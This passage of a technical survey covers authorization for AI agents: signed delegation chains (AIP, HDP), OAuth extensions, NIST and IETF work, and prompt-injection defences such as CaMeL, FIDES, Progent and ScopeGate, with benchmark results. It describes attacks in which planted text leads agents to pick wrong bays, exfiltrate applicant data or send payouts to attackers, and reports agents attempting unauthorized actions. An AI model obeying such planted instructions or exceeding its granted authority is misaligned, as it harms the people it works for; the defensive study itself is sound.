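Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, covers only purchases. A buyer who is present signs a "mandate" for a specific basket at a specific price. If the agent will shop later, the buyer signs a mandate that sets limits, such as a maximum price. Purchases are easier to authorize precisely than most tasks, because a basket and a price define exactly what the buyer agreed to. Prakash mentions a similar proposal from Mastercard, Verifiable Intent.

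### Overhead and attack tests

Of these proposals, AIP has the most detailed published measurements. Prakash tested versions in two programming languages, Rust and Python:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifying a single-step token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Verifying a chain of five delegations | Under 1 ms |
| Size of each added delegation | 340 to 380 bytes |
| Delay added to an MCP call | 0.22 ms |
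| Delay added to a task by several agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms, or 0.086% of the total |

The last row implies a task of about 2.7 seconds, so signatures add a trivial delay for agents that wait on a language model. The delay should also be acceptable for robot 2. Even a processor a hundred times slower than Prakash's would verify a single-step token in about 5 milliseconds, and a shelf-carrying robot can wait that long before it sets off.

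Prakash also made 600 attack attempts in six categories, and AIP rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the software enforces the rules in the token. The variety of attacks matters more than their number, because the verifier is ordinary software that should give the same answer whenever it sees the same fault. The protocol's designer chose which attacks to test. In two categories, one of which involved passing a grant on too many times, only AIP's chained tokens caught the attacks. That result partly reflects the choice of tests, since a token without a chain can't enforce a limit on the chain's length.

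The other designs have less supporting evidence. Dalugoda bases the argument for HDP's security on the known strength of its signature method, not on attack tests. South and colleagues presented a framework but did not measure its performance. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes tokens based on macaroons, but according to Prakash it has no implementation to test.

Both AIP and HDP sign with Ed25519, one of the elliptic-curve methods that Valsorda, after the NSA's warning in December 2026, inferred were probably broken or weakened. Both designs could in principle use another method, but a replacement would make chains much larger. With the smallest signature in ML-DSA, the post-quantum standard, five AIP delegations would grow from under 2 kilobytes to more than 13. AIP sends its token in a request header when it uses MCP, and many web servers by default reject headers larger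 than about 8 kilobytes. *NIST NCCoE Public Comment*, from the small vendor GrokingClaw, describes an agent identity tool that already uses Ed25519 and ML-DSA together.

### Replay, revocation and exact actions

A valid delegation chain may be a replay of an old one. HDP limits replays by giving each token an expiry time, 24 hours by default, and tying it to one session. Someone who copies a token can't use it in a later session, but can reuse it in the same session until it expires. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for sensitive work.

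OAuth has a partial remedy for stolen tokens called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The authorization server ties a token to the agent's public key, and the agent has to prove with each request that it holds the matching private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. The proof covers the web address and type of the request but not its contents, so it would not stop the fleet manager from using a token meant for bay 4 to request bay 5.

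To prevent that, the grant itself has to describe the action. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for a detailed permission instead of a broad one. The more exact the grant, the less a misled agent can do with it:

| What the supervisor grants | What a misled scheduling agent could still do |
|---|---|
| Move robots | Send any robot to any bay |
| Move delivery 318 until noon | Choose the wrong bay, or repeat the move |
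| Have robot 2 take delivery 318 to bay 4 once, before 09:30 | Request the move at a bad moment, or not at all |

The token alone cannot ensure that a grant is used only once, so robot 2 has to keep a record of the grants it has used. Naming the robot in the grant makes this simple, because no other robot needs that record. If any robot could accept the grant, each might accept it once unless they all shared a record.

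Exact grants also require the supervisor to approve every move, which brings back the risk of careless approval that NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* calls "consent fatigue". As a compromise, a chain lets the supervisor approve the delivery and the scheduling agent narrow the grant to one move. But then the agent chooses the bay, and the supervisor's signature does not cover that choice.

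HDP has no list of cancelled tokens, which makes a grant easy to verify offline but difficult to withdraw. If a supervisor changes her mind, a token she has already issued remains valid until it expires or the session ends. A competing draft, the Intent Provenance Protocol, requires agents to consult a central register before every action. Cancellation then takes effect almost immediately, but a robot that loses its connection must either stop or act without checking. For moves that take a few minutes, short-lived grants are the better choice, because the robot needs a new grant for its next job anyway.

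### Genuine signatures from a misled agent

Suppose the scheduling agent believes bay 4 is out of order because of the supplier's note. The supervisor's grant also covers bay 5, so the agent signs a narrower grant for bay 5 and the fleet manager passes it on. Robot 2 then goes to the wrong bay, even though every signature is genuine and each step narrows the one before it.

Dalugoda acknowledges this limit. HDP can reveal an injected action if the agent adds no line to the chain, because the action then has no matching authorization. But it can't detect when a misled agent adds a genuine line that misdescribes what the agent is doing. Investigators could still use the signed records afterward to see that the supervisor allowed three bays and that the scheduling agent chose the wrong one, so they would know where to look for the misleading text.

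Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should verify the delegation chain and reject the order if the check fails. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, two models acted on false claims more often when they had evidence that the sender was genuine and had authority. A signature on a mistaken request could have the same effect, so passing the check should not weaken the agent's other safeguards.

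Delegation chains also reveal a lot about the people who start them. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company in that transaction needs all of this information, but a full delegation record could give it to every one of them. HDP tokens are signed but not encrypted, and removing the person's identity invalidates the main signature, so Dalugoda advises using identifiers that mean nothing to outsiders. In Flanagan's view, a service can often verify that an agent has authority without identifying who granted it. Robot 2 likewise needs to verify that somebody entitled to release delivery 318 did so, but it doesn't need the supervisor's name.

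### NIST's project and the internet drafts

In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposing a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Public comments closed on 2 April.

NIST has since published a summary of the more than 600 responses, and its August post discusses problems drawn from them. People share their own passwords with agents, so a service can't distinguish the agent from its user. Developers give agents long-lived keys that anyone who finds them can use. Agents often have much broader access than a task requires, and those that run on a person's computer may be able to do everything that person's account allows, which is ambient authority, as in Hardy's compiler. NIST mostly proposes using existing standards, such as OAuth and DPoP, and giving each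 agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it.

This is sensible for most companies, because a signed delegation chain achieves little if the last agent also has its user's password, but it leaves the multi-step problem to newer work. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed in October. NCCoE is still planning the project. According to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper has "AI"), it is accepting further comments on a rolling basis, and the responses will inform a draft project description.

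The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has several related drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so publication does not mean that the organisation endorses it. HDP is one of them. When Prakash reviewed others in early 2026, they covered separate parts of the problem:

| Draft | What it adds | What Prakash found missing |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | A model that combines existing identity standards | A finished section on security |
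| A WIMSE draft | A credential that ties an agent to its owner | Delegation over several steps |
| Agentic JWT | Signed tokens with details about the agent | A way for the holder to narrow a token |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents | The original user's identity, carried from service to service | Narrowing at each step, and use between organisations |

Prakash, who was comparing these drafts with a protocol of his own, says the agent version of Transaction Tokens doesn't ensure that authority shrinks as agents pass it on. NIST is more optimistic, and describes Transaction Tokens as a way to help ensure this.

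In November 2026, the IETF groups responsible for OAuth and for the identities of running programs (WIMSE) held a joint session at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. According to Flanagan, they discussed an old ambiguity in OAuth, which has not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent starts helpers. If ten copies of the scheduling agent share one identity, robot 2 can't determine which of them received the supervisor's grant, and the supervisor can't withdraw it from one copy alone. A separate "birds of a feather" session considered how to trace delegation between agents. The IETF typically holds such sessions before deciding whether to set up a working group, so a common standard for tracing delegation probably won't be ready soon.

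## Enforcing permissions outside the language model, 2025 and 2026

A signed delegation chain can show that the supervisor let the scheduling agent choose between bays 3, 4 and 5, but it can't show that a supplier's note determined the choice. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 are built for the possibility that text may mislead the model at any time, and they use ordinary code to decide which of the model's proposed actions go ahead. The best known is Google DeepMind's CaMeL. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes a description of CaMeL as treating language models as "fundamentally untrusted components".

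### How CaMeL handles one request

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models. One plans without seeing untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds labels and a policy check, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

Suppose the supervisor tells an agent, "Send Friday's bay schedule to the carrier's dispatcher. Her address is in this week's emails." One of those emails comes from a stranger and gives a false address.

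1. The planning model receives the supervisor's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has the reading model find the address, opens the schedule and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them where the planning model can't see them.
3. The reading model searches the emails and returns an address. The stranger's email can't make it send anything, but may lead it to return the false address.
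4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending the file, the interpreter gives the proposed call and its labels to a policy, a small piece of code that allows or refuses the call.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's schedule | The warehouse's own files | Warehouse staff and the carrier |
| Dispatcher's address | This week's emails, through the reading model | The supervisor and the emails' senders |

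The warehouse's policy might allow files to be sent only to addresses that the supervisor typed or the company directory supplied. This address came from an email, so the policy would block the call. Splitting the agent in two would not have blocked it by itself, because the program was correct and only the address was wrong.

The policy would also refuse the dispatcher's real address if it came from an email, since it checks where an address came from and not whether it is right. The supervisor would have to type it in. (CaMeL's designers call their labels "capabilities", but the labels describe a value and do not grant access to an object.)

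CaMeL checks each call just before making it, which is awkward for robots. If the policy refuses the third step of a plan, robot 2 may already have left a crate in the aisle. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before any of it runs. They turn it into a model of every path it could take, and test rules about the order of events. A warehouse rule might be:

A[¬ enter(bay 4) U confirm_empty(bay 4)]

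A means "on every path" and U means "until", so no path may enter bay 4 before the program has confirmed that the bay is empty. If a path breaks the rule, the software shows that path to the planning model, which can repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. Checks that depend on actual values, such as who may read a file, still have to wait until the program runs.

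### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel agencies and team chats, with an attacker's instructions planted in the data. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in its original tests on AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) later tested five newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. They enabled no data policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. One member of the team had also worked on CaMeL.

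| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planning model has to write code for data it has not seen. CaMeL worked reasonably well only after the researchers added a description of each tool's output format.

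On this benchmark, CaMeL appears to be a poor trade-off for the strongest models, which lost 13 points of useful work to prevent attacks that almost never succeeded anyway. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, however, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to other research in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. CaMeL's protection does not depend on how well a model recognises an attack.

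### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail in a team even if every agent runs it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents asked to fetch information about job applicants from a database and send a summary to a colleague. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent therefore followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the data to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

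The fleet manager would be exposed in the same way if the scheduling agent pasted a supplier's note into a request for a move. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in the benchmark worked this way. The team also proved that the gap exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if one tool returns untrusted data and users can ask for fairly ordinary combinations of steps.

The proposed remedy splits each request into two parts, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The scheduling agent would send the instruction "move the delivery named in the attached data" and attach the delivery's number as a labelled value, which the fleet manager's planning model never reads. No attack succeeded with this change, but the task completion rate fell by another 3.2 points on average. Both agents also have to support the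 two-part format, which is easier to arrange inside one company than between a warehouse and its suppliers.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data but lets the agent plan one step at a time. A value made from trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If the supervisor and the carrier may read the schedule, and the supervisor and the payroll office may read the wage list, only the supervisor may read a report that combines them.

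Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows an agent to take a consequential action, such as moving a robot, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. The second allows it to send data only to people allowed to read it. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model at first. The model can open the text, but all its later decisions then count as untrusted, so the first policy blocks consequential actions.

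In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21, and enforcing the policies reduced it to zero. The zero partly reflects the set-up, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a warehouse has to decide which fields to distrust before it knows where an attack will come from.

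The policies also blocked a lot of useful work:

| Tasks | Completed by an ordinary agent | Completed by FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Team messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling hidden values. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other losses were intended. Many banking tasks, for instance, told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

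FIDES's guarantee covers the data an agent sends, but someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about the data it has read.

### Rules for each task in Progent

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a short list of permitted tool calls for each task, and ordinary code blocks any call that doesn't match the list. For a request to take delivery 318 to bay 4, the list might allow the move tool only with those two values. Progent uses no data labels.

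The model may propose changes to the list as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can settle questions of formal logic, then checks whether the new list would allow any call that the old one did not. If so, the change needs approval. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once. The set of permitted calls therefore never grows without approval, even if an attacker misleads the model that writes the rules.

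With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents lost little useful work in either case. The guarantee is limited because the solver can't verify that the first list was right. Removing permissions can also do harm. If the list allows bays 3, 4 and 5, a misleading note could cause the model to remove bays 3 and 4, leaving only bay 5, the wrong one.

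| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | A developer, as code | The operator, who labels data sources and sets a rule for each tool | A language model for each task, within any fixed rules the operator adds |
| What the design guarantees | Untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, and every call passes the policy | No untrusted text influences a consequential action, and data goes only to permitted readers | The set of permitted calls grows only with approval |
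| Completed tasks lost in tests | 13 to 22 points | 16 to 46 points | Few |

The losses come from different models and benchmarks, so they are only roughly comparable, but the design with the smallest loss also has the weakest guarantees. It is the easiest to add to an existing agent, because it sits between the agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent.

Letting a model write the rules is the most disputed part of Progent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that updates depend on the model filtering out malicious instructions, but also calls handwritten policies error-prone. The solver partly addresses the objection about updates, because a misled model can propose a broader list but can't put it into effect. When the model writes the first list, it sees only the user's request and the available tools, so the main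 risk then is a mistake rather than an attack.

### Giving an agent a tool and authorizing its use

Common software for building agents doesn't include such checks by default, according to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), an audit published in June. It covered LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. Mellafe Zuvic traced fixed versions of their public code to see whether, after a model issues a tool call, ordinary code checks the actual values in the call against a policy and blocks the call if the check fails.

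All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checked the values by default. In the warehouse, suppose a supplier's note leads the scheduling agent to request a move of delivery 402, which the supervisor never released:

| Check | Result for "move delivery 402 to bay 5" | Present by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have the move tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the delivery and bay numbers in the right format? | Yes | Usually |
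| May the agent make this particular move? | No | No |

Without the last check, the software acts as a confused deputy, because it treats the model's choice of values as permission to use them. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's standard code carried out a request to send payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, refused the same request because the account was not on the merchant's approved list. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and 29 more from a model that learned from each refusal. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was not a number, so such guards need testing too.

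One person carried out the audit and also built the proposed remedy. The audit covers only public code, and Stripe's servers may make further checks. Developers can add a check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic does not call the lack of a default check a vulnerability. But a developer who assumes that a list of tools is a list of permissions may not realise that a check is missing.

The gap matters most for cheap models, which companies are likely to use for high-volume work. In a related sandbox test of 27 models, which used attacks disguised as part of the task, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual models varied widely.

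Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Progent does not meet this requirement, because some of its rules come from a model. For a robot, a sensible compromise would be for people to write the firm limits, such as which bays robots may enter, and for a model to narrow them for each task. Progent supports this because its fixed rules take priority over the model's.

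### Limits that get lost between components

Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, sorts recent work into four areas: writing policies, identifying agents and delegating to them, checking actions, and controlling the flow of information. Each area now has working designs. The survey focuses mainly on the risk that these designs can fail in combination even when each works correctly.

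In one of its examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential with only a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential, so the limits on content and recipient no longer apply. A fleet would have the same problem if the supervisor's grant named delivery 318 but the fleet manager's login to robot 2 allowed any move.

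Limits on quantity can also fail. If a user wants one item and the agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one, they may buy two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it. If the purchase request then times out, it may still have gone through, so the system has to keep the reservation until it confirms the outcome.

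Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that an OAuth token's contents stay fixed once a server issues it, while an agent's situation keeps changing. Their framework, from June 2026, treats delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "only inside the company network", and checks them at every request. It adds the agent's limits to an organisation's existing access rules, so the organisation does not have to write a new set for its agents. A condition that bay 4 is empty would do the same job as the scanner's statement in a macaroon, but the guard itself would have to contact the scanner at each request.

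### When the next step depends on untrusted text

CaMeL handles an instruction like "send this file to that person" much better than "do what the morning's list says", because its planning model has to write the program before the system reads the list. The planner can include alternatives, such as one step if the list mentions a delay and another if it doesn't, but the agent can't take a step the planner didn't foresee. An attacker may therefore influence which alternative runs but can't add one.

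Costa and colleagues found that tasks of this kind make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its banking and team messaging tasks. The scheduling agent's job is closer to banking and messaging, since delivery notes often determine what has to happen next.

FIDES offers a partial solution. A separate model reads the untrusted text and may answer only yes or no, or pick from a short list. The planning model can safely see an answer this limited because it can't contain a new instruction. A policy may then allow the agent to act on the answer.

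Zhou and Zhang object that a short answer can still carry a whole decision. In their example, a false "yes" to the question of whether someone has approved a draft for release outside the company would be enough to leak it. Similarly, if the scheduling agent asks whether bay 4 is out of order and the answer comes from a supplier's note, a false "yes" sends the robot to bay 5. Limiting the length of an answer prevents it from carrying new instructions, but the policy also has to state who may answer which question. A supplier may report what is in a crate, but information about whether the bay is open must come from the supervisor or the bay's own sensors.

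### Policies that allow too much

A permission check blocks only what its policy forbids. Most of Progent's failures on the second benchmark occurred because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task required. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write the rules by hand, the rules stopped every attack.

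Progent also doesn't cover attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades an agent to prefer one of several valid products. The supplier who gets a delivery moved first by calling it urgent does much the same. Labels could help, because a policy could require the delivery order to depend only on the supervisor's data, but the agent would then have to ignore a true report from anyone else that medicine is about to spoil.

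Benchmarks tend to miss overly broad policies. They record what an agent did, so a permission that no attack used does not show up in the results. Zhou and Zhang recommend also measuring which unauthorized actions a policy would have allowed.

### Users who approve everything

When a policy blocks a call, the system can ask a person instead of abandoning the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that earlier studies exaggerated when they reported that these defences lose up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo. Those studies counted a blocked call as a failure, but compared the result with unprotected agents that in practice often need a person's approval for every consequential action. By this argument, labels reduce the number of approvals needed, because the system has to ask only when it can't establish that an action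 is allowed.

The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the policies so that the model can avoid unnecessary requests. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. But if someone has slipped an eleventh job into the email and the user doesn't notice, vouching for the email authorizes that job too. A separate request for each job would at least have displayed it.

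These savings should limit the consent fatigue that NIST describes. Shi and colleagues tested the worst case by approving every expansion automatically, and their main result, that 1.0% of attacks succeeded, comes from this test. When a person reviewed every list, no attacks succeeded. A careless user therefore kept most of the protection, partly because the model that wrote the rules often didn't follow the planted instructions and so never proposed the dangerous permission. If an attack on that model worked better, security would depend more on the user's judgement.

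In Progent's tests, only 6% of changes to the rules needed approval. That is encouraging, but a software setting approved every request, so the tests don't show how people behave after months of such requests. Kolluri and colleagues likewise assumed that a person would approve every blocked action in a successful task.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and telling the user what extra access a new request would allow. The supervisor's screen would then show "also allow bay 5 for delivery 318" instead of "allow the agent to continue?".
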